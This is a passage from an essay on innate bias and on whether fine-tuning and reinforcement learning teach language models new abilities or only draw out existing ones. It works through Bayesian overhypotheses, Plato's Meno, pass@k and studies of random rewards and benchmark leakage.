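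The last point is right, and the proposal also explains why comparing a child with a model that trained on far more text is unfair to both sides. But the rest of the proposal fails by the linguists' own definition of evolution, "blind variation and environmental selection operating over populations across generations". Gradient descent is not blind, because it calculates which way to move each weight. It also adjusts a single network, so there is no population to select from.

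Evolution and pretraining also produce different results. Evolution has to pass its results through a genome, which can't give a baby the Dutch word for "cheese". Pretraining leaves all its results directly in the weights, including thousands of words. If pretraining counts as evolution, then a trained model's vocabulary is innate, even though everyone agrees that children learn those same words.

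Zador makes the comparison more carefully. He says it would be "just as accurate (or inaccurate)" to call supervised learning "supervised evolution", because a network trained from random weights has to do the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime. On this view, networks can still provide evidence about how children learn. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on about as much text as a child hears, so evolutionary amounts of data can't explain what the networks learned.

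Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro offer a test. If training gives a model something like Universal Grammar, the model should learn an unfamiliar human language from little data and have as much trouble as people do with an impossible one. Jia and colleagues' largest model learned altered English easily, which is evidence against this, but a fair test would need a language unlike any in the model's training data.

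### Learning what kind of rule to expect

The bias a learner brings to new examples can come from its own earlier experience as well as from evolution. Nelson Goodman called this kind of learned bias an *overhypothesis*, a generalisation about what kinds of generalisation to expect.

Suppose someone has several large bags of marbles, each marble black or white. She draws four marbles from each of three bags. All four are black from the first bag, white from the second and black from the third. She then draws one white marble from a fourth bag. She will expect the next marble from that bag to be white too, although a single marble is very weak evidence about a bag's contents.

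To see how the earlier bags justify this, let her consider just two overhypotheses. One is that every bag holds a single colour, with black and white equally likely. The other is that every bag is an even mixture. Four black marbles in a row have a probability of 1/2 if bags have one colour (the chance that this is a black bag) and 1/16 if they are mixed. So each of the three bags favours the first overhypothesis by a factor of 8, and together they favour it by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. If she began with no preference, then after one white marble from the new bag

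P(next is white) = (512/513) × 1 + (1/513) × 1/2 ≈ 0.999

Without the first three bags, the same marble would have given her only 0.75. The earlier bags contained no information about the colour of this one, but from them she learned how much she could infer from a single marble.

Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum generalised this in 2007, in a model that Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, describes. In place of two overhypotheses it has a number, α, for how mixed bags tend to be. With two equally common colours, the chance that a second marble matches the first is

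(1 + α/2) / (1 + α)

This is 0.995 when α is 0.01 and 0.505 when α is 100. The learner estimates α from all the bags together while it works out what is in each one.

Children do something similar when they learn nouns, which usually name things that share a shape but not a colour. In a study that Cacioli cites, 17-month-olds who spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape began to extend other new names by shape as well. Nobody had taught them that shape matters, and a psychologist who met them only afterwards might have thought their preference for shape was innate.

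Cacioli tested whether small transformers form this overhypothesis when trained only to predict the next word. The training text described imaginary objects in sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" is a shape that all blickets share and the next two words are a colour and a texture that vary. After training on 32 such nouns, every model could distinguish the right shape for a familiar noun from a wrong one, but on new nouns they scored between 50% and 52%, which is chance. The text contained enough evidence to learn the regularity, since an ideal Bayesian learner given the same text found it easily.

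The result is weaker than it sounds because no learner could beat chance on the main test, with or without the overhypothesis. The model had to choose between two shapes for a new noun without any example of the thing it named.

A smaller follow-up was fairer. Cacioli gave the models one example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and then asked about zulls. The correct shape word's average rank improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when he asked about a different new noun, so the models had merely become more likely to repeat a recent word. This result is inconclusive because the models had never trained on the new nouns, and their internal signals for all of them were nearly identical. A model that had learned that zulls share a shape would still fail if it could not distinguish "zull" from the other new nouns.

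### Training a prior into a network

Other researchers have given networks a learned bias on purpose. R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They began with a prior over simple artificial languages, in which languages with short descriptions are more likely, and transferred it to a network in two nested loops:

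1. Draw a language at random from the prior.
2. Let a copy of the network train on a few sentences of it, and measure how well the copy then predicts other sentences of the same language.
3. Adjust the network's *starting* weights so that this brief training would have worked better.
4. Repeat with thousands of other languages.

This process gives the network weights from which it can quickly learn a language of that sort, without teaching it any particular one. McCoy and Griffiths found that the network could learn new artificial languages from few examples, about as well as the Bayesian model that had supplied the prior. Unlike that model, it could also train on millions of words of real English, where it did slightly better than an ordinary network.

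Shuvaev and colleagues' outer loop rewarded networks for what they could do before any learning, and produced innate knowledge but no gain in learning speed. McCoy and Griffiths' loop rewarded networks for what they could do after a little learning, and produced an innate means of learning. Evolution could favour either, since an animal that has to run from predators an hour after birth needs innate knowledge, and a child who may be born among speakers of any language needs an innate means of learning. Cacioli reports that Lake and Baroni used a similar procedure in 2023 to train transformers that combined familiar parts systematically, which their networks on SCAN had failed to do.

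A cruder method, with no inner loop, is to train a model on a formal language before training it on ordinary text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Michael Hu and colleagues did this with a language of matching brackets. A model with a billion weights reached the same loss as one trained only on ordinary text, using about a third less training data overall. The attention units that specialised during the bracket phase remained important for grammar afterwards, even though the bracket language contained no words. The same method improved PoSH-Bench's small transformers less consistently.

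The networks learned all these biases, but each bias began as a researcher's idea of what language is like. McCoy and Griffiths chose the prior. Hu and colleagues chose brackets because human sentences contain phrases within phrases.

### The case for starting with more

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, thinks this sort of bias is still far too little. He holds that brains have, from the start, a capacity to model a changing world, infer its state from what they perceive, and choose actions by their likely results. An animal compares actions by weighing the possible rewards of each, adjusted for their probability, against its downsides. He argues that these capacities make it possible to learn so much from so little, and that they do not emerge from learning to predict patterns. A mouse has a brain about a thousandth the size of ours and no store of training data, yet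 it finds its way through new places and around new obstacles.

He would build machines the same way, with a program that represents possible worlds and reasons about them by Bayes' rule. A language model would translate sentences into that program's terms without doing the reasoning itself. He says the pieces exist only as small prototypes.

Part of his evidence is that language models perform unevenly. In December 2025, he says, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard competition for American high-school students but under 75% on one for third and fourth graders. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 230 models that take both images and text. The models did worse on abilities that develop in infancy, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists, than on ones that children acquire later. Increasing model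 size also improved the early abilities less than the later ones.

This is good evidence that the models acquire abilities in a different order from children, but weaker evidence that they lack something innate. Babies see objects disappear and reappear all day, while these models trained largely on text and pictures, in which objects seldom do either. The work on chicks suggests how much can depend on seeing continuous views. Tenenbaum's argument about mice is stronger, since a mouse has so little time to learn. But it shows that mice start with rich structure, not that every learner must. The structure he describes is also mostly general, since world models and choices by expected reward apply to food, predators and other mice alike. Buckner's moderate empiricist could accept structure of that kind.

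### Where the regress ends

By Mitchell's argument, a chain of learned biases has to end in something unlearned. The marbles show why explaining a bias by an earlier one can still be progress. After three bags, the learner has a strong bias that lets her judge a new bag by one marble. To acquire it, she only had to assume that bags resemble each other in how mixed they are. She also had twelve marbles to learn how mixed they are, compared with one for the colour of the new bag. Each step back can therefore start from a weaker assumption and use more evidence, and the last assumption might be as weak and general as Hume's custom or an untrained network's preference for simple functions.

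A learner must always start with some built-in structure. A learner who treated every bag as a separate problem could open a thousand and still know nothing about the next. A general bias alone has seldom been enough in the experiments so far. The transformers that learned to see shapes needed a hint about colour, and McCoy and Griffiths' network needed a well-chosen supply of languages.

Natural selection ends the chain in a different way because, unlike an inquiry, it requires no target and no way of recognising an answer. Variants arise whether or not they are useful, and those that leave more offspring become common. Structure that suits the world can therefore accumulate without any earlier knowledge of the world, which Plato's appeal to former lives could not explain.

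Selection still has a bias in Mitchell's sense, because the way genomes encode brains makes some brains much easier to evolve than others. Selection can explain why animals expect the regularities they do, but it doesn't answer Hume, because it gives no reason to think those regularities will last. An inherited expectation helps only while the world stays like the one in which the animal's ancestors survived.

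A network's built-in structure comes from its designers, who choose the architecture, the loss and the data. Their choices can usually be traced back further, to what engineers learned from earlier failures and to the evolution of the brains they learned with. Convolution has a more direct link to evolution, since its inventors drew partly on the structure of the visual cortex, as Zador points out. Sometimes, though, a designer's choice supplies part of the answer to the task, as the mask for addition did, and the built-in structure is then mostly what the engineer knew.

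Pretraining is the closest thing to Plato's story, because a language model that answers a geometry question after fine-tuning has probably already trained on the relevant theorem many times. A genome, by contrast, does not contain the facts that an animal will later learn, and the bracket language contained no English. Pretraining explains when the model acquired the theorem, but not how it got from the examples to the theorem. That question remains, now for a much larger set of examples.

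## Whether questions and fine-tuning teach or draw out

Socrates insists that he teaches the boy nothing and only asks him questions. Many engineers similarly think that a model acquires its abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning only brings them out. Improved accuracy alone cannot show whether they are right because, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, accuracy can rise whether fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one.

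To tell teaching from drawing out, we need to know what the learner could do before, what help it received, and how much information about the answer the help contained. Picking one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* *bits* of information, so picking one of two takes 1 bit and one of eight takes 3. Help mostly draws out what the learner already had if it supplies only the last few bits, and it teaches if it supplies most of the answer. The difference is a matter of degree, and a single lesson can do both.

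### What Socrates' questions contained

In the *Meno*, each of the boy's yes-or-no answers gives Socrates at most one bit of information. The boy gets his information from the wording of Socrates' questions, which can contain any amount. For example, someone who asks "Isn't Ulaanbaatar the capital of Mongolia?" teaches the capital to a listener who didn't know it.

Socrates' biggest hint is the diagonal he draws, which teaches the boy where to look. His four small squares have nine corners, and 36 straight lines join one corner to another. Eight of these are diagonals of a small square. A boy who picked one of the 36 at random would be right 8 times in 36, so the drawing gave him log₂(36/8), or about 2.2 bits, of information. It gave far more help to a boy who was still answering in numbers, since no number he could name would have been right.

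Socrates may also have taught the boy that the tilted square has an area of 8. To find out, he could have drawn a different line and asked equally encouraging questions about it. If the boy agreed again, he would only have been following Socrates' lead, but if he counted the triangles and objected, he would have been using his own judgement. Plato does not include this test, but researchers have tried something like it on neural networks, using rewards that don't depend on whether an answer is right.

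### How much a reward contains

In *reinforcement learning* on checkable problems, a model writes many attempts at each problem without being shown a solution. A program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

A reward with two possible values carries at most one bit per attempt, and less when the outcome is predictable. If attempts succeed with probability *p*, the average number of bits is

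−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the entropy of the outcome (success or failure) is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.14 bits when *p* is 0.02. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses a related quantity, −log₂ *p*, for the number of bits a model still lacks to be certain of success. For a model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts, this is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

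If each reward conveys at most one bit, a run of 100,000 attempts could still convey up to 100,000 bits, about as much as 2,000 words of plain text. So the one-bit limit does not prove that rewards can only draw out what a system already knows.

### A thousand demonstrations

The best-known version of the drawing-out view is the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while fine-tuning teaches it which formats to use with its users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen replies, and it followed instructions well.

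Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, took away more of the help. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 replies without the instructions that had prompted them, so no example showed how a reply depends on a request. They also tried narrow training and no training at all. A language model then compared the results with replies from an ordinarily fine-tuned copy, and 50% would mean equal quality:

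| Help | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Replies without instructions | 43.3% |
| Poems with their titles | 22.9% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% |

The three rules gradually raised the probability of ending the reply, penalised repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. Rules like these cannot teach a model to write a recipe, so it must have had that ability from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues also found that, before any fine-tuning, the model gave the right reply to an instruction a higher probability than a reply to some other instruction about 80% of the time. It already linked instructions to replies and mainly lacked the tendency to reply at all.

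The pretraining text may have contained instructions with replies, which would make this less surprising. But an OLMo model whose makers had not intentionally included such pairs gave similar results. The experiments are strong evidence that fine-tuning draws out instruction following. They are weaker evidence about harder tasks, where critics of the hypothesis found that performance keeps improving long after the first few examples.

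Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated the hypothesis so that researchers could measure it. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a score δ as

C(*T*, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on *T*

and C(*T*, δ | θ) as the same length for a program that can also use a model's weights, θ. The hypothesis then says that for many tasks the first length is great and the second is small. As with Kolmogorov complexity, nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it.

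On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B to 72.2%. A smaller OLMo model reached 67.6% with pretrained weights, but with random weights its best score was 1.1%, even with much longer programs. The ability therefore cannot have come from the few hundred bytes.

The best scores needed much larger programs. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the GSM8K score stopped rising only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes. Shorter programs may exist, but on this evidence the hypothesis holds for a good score and is unproven for the best one, which is roughly what the critics said.

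Some fine-tuning teaches models new facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes models that learned the identifiers a medical catalogue assigns to its terms. They learned an identifier faster if they already had some trace of it. A term's identifier can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model that had no trace of it must have learned it from the training examples.

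### One success in many attempts

The sharpest dispute is about reinforcement learning. To find out whether a model could already solve a problem before this training, researchers give the starting model many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The pass@k measure comes from tests of programs that write code, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026). If a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time (*p* = 0.02), at least one of 128 attempts succeeds about 92% of the time.

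Training can improve pass@1 and still reduce pass@*k*. Suppose a model starts with a 2% chance on each of two problems, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero:

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 92% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and that the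 starting model limits what the trained one can do. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve, as one would expect, since a written solution contains far more information than a single reward.

Lucky guesses do not explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the starting model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school problems it could solve, and found sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of them. Code that passes a full set of tests is even harder to write by luck.

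The training method suggests why models lose solutions. A common method, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same problem and credits each with its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens 85% of the time when *p* is 0.02. Training on other problems still changes the model's behavior, however. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore predicts losses mainly on problems that the starting model rarely solves but would probably solve at least once in 256 attempts.

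### What the gains consist of

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. An attempt that reaches the length limit before giving an answer scores zero however good it is, so Yang divided each gain into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from answering within the limit more often, and *reliability* is the gain from being right more often once finished. *Reach* is the gain from solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight tries, minus the loss from the reverse.

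When the limit was tight, finishing answers within it accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting model had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only five held up after resampling or reading the answers.

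One of the 20 was a version of ProRL, the best-known counterexample to Yue and colleagues. ProRL's developers claimed that much longer training lets a model solve some problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. On Yang's physics problems, ProRL's whole gain came from finishing more answers within the limit used in its training. This weakens the claim without refuting it, because Yang tested only physics and mathematics and allowed only eight tries. All 20 starting models had also already trained on stronger models' reasoning, which may have left less for rewards to add.

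Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model that reinforcement learning had improved from a 10.0% to a 19.3% success rate on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They tried to recover this gain without training the starting model. They let the starting model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two favoured different next tokens (words or pieces of words). This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the success rate to 18.4%. Making the starting model begin with the word "Alright", with no other change, raised the rate from 10.0% to 13.2%.

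"Alright" contains no mathematics, so that third of the gain is a clear case of drawing out. The 4% is harder to classify. The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model chose nearly 250 tokens in each. With that much help, the untrained model can hardly be said to have solved the problems alone. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reproduces the trained models' accuracy with an add-on of less than 0.5% of the weights. That shows how little has to change, but the add-on learned its changes from the trained model.

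### New procedures from old parts

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion using a task whose every step they could check. They pretrained a small transformer on strings of letters that change by fixed rules, such as "ae" becoming "c" and "bc" becoming "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it only for reducing a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. The hard problems need more steps than fit within that limit.

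On the 32 hardest test problems, the pretrained model failed in all 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a", which never happened in the pretraining data. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After training, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve one step at a time. Before training, it had rarely solved such problems even in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut in seven of the nine circuits tested, though nobody had demonstrated the shortcut and no training problem had required it.

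The token limit made these problems hard, so the result may not contradict Yue and colleagues, though it seems to. The starting version of Qwen solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, and with a higher limit it might have solved many of the others slowly. Yang would then count much of the gain as finishing. The merged steps were still new, however. The model built them from steps it could already perform, and the reward did not indicate how to merge them.

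A model that sometimes gets each step of a problem right may still almost never solve the whole problem. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it gets all ten right about six times in a million, and has a 0.6% chance of doing so at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the problem in a single attempt 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that rewards can create complex abilities by improving simple ones.

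The model still has to learn the component skills in training, though. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), researchers left a third of the elementary skills out of reinforcement learning, and training on the rest did not make up for the omission. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the small transformer learned to merge steps reliably only if its pretraining had included chains of reductions. The same number of isolated reductions was not enough.

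In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied when reinforcement learning finds a rare solution. In their text game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better bet. They pretrained small models from scratch on generated games, so they knew how often the models had seen a switch to the hammer at that point. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer.

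With four to eight times as many attempts, however, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch of the 1-in-232 kind. The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won. A run with about 35 such groups expected had an even chance of learning it. If *q* is the chance that a single attempt uses the hammer and wins, the chance that at least one in a group of *N* attempts does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, which is the pass@*k* formula again. With *q* = 0.001 and groups of 16, the chance is 1.6% per group, so a run would need about 2,200 groups to expect 35.

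Nobody knows whether 35 is the right figure for large language models, but the mechanism explains why both sides have evidence. Training suppresses rare solutions when there are too few successes, as Yue and colleagues observed, and can make them routine when there are enough. Most released models seem to have gained little beyond reliability, but this looks like a limit of their training runs rather than of reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that standard training learns nothing from the problems that most need new reasoning, and tries to overcome it by changing the order of the problems.

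### Rewards that contain no information

A reward given regardless of the answer cannot teach a model which answers are correct. Yet when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards in 2025, its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on problems from AIME 2025.

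Random rewards affect training even though the updates they cause should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attributed this to *clipping*, a limit on how far one training step can change a probability. They argued that clipping amplifies what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen included reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that, under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

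*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation for the gains, that Qwen had already seen the test problems in pretraining. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could write out the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new set of problems that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also traces the gains to memorised problems in Qwen models and finds no such effect in Llama or OLMo.

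*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled, because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Still, the leak is the best-supported explanation for MATH-500, since it accounts for both the failure on new problems and the difference between models. If the leak is the cause, random rewards drew out answers Qwen already remembered, not an ability to do mathematics. Meno could vouch that nobody had taught the boy geometry, but few people can vouch that a language model was not trained on a published test.

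### What a claim of latent ability must add

It is too easy to show that a learner already had an ability if the learner gets unlimited attempts. The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random is right about once in a thousand tries. Its pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts is right, is 64%, though it knows no mathematics. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning partly for this reason, but they concede that with an astronomical number of attempts even random words would eventually form a correct solution. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out more generally that as *k* grows, pass@*k* comes to measure only whether the chance of success is above zero. A language model gives practically every string some chance, including wrong answers.

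Researchers who claim that a learner has a latent ability should report how far it was from the answer. A program that picks each word at random from a list of 50,000 needs about 7,800 bits of information to reach a particular 500-word solution, while a model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts needs 5.6 bits. Researchers should also fix the number of attempts in advance and show that the learner does much better than guessing.

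An ability counts as latent only if the successful attempts succeed for the right reasons, not by luck, and the answers have not leaked, since the model could have stored leaked answers. Finally, the help must contain too little information to account for the improvement. An untrained network that gets the same help and still scores at the bottom, like the OLMo model with random weights, is good evidence of that. By these standards, instruction following was latent in Llama-2. In the logic circuits, the single steps were latent but the merged steps were not.

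Even a model that meets all these conditions may be unable to use what it has. Pass@128 counts a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts is right, but identifying the right attempt takes up to 7 bits of information. In these experiments a checking program supplies that information. The model may have produced as many as 127 wrong answers along with the right one, and unless it can tell which is right, it is in the position Meno described, of someone who finds the answer without knowing it is what he was looking for.
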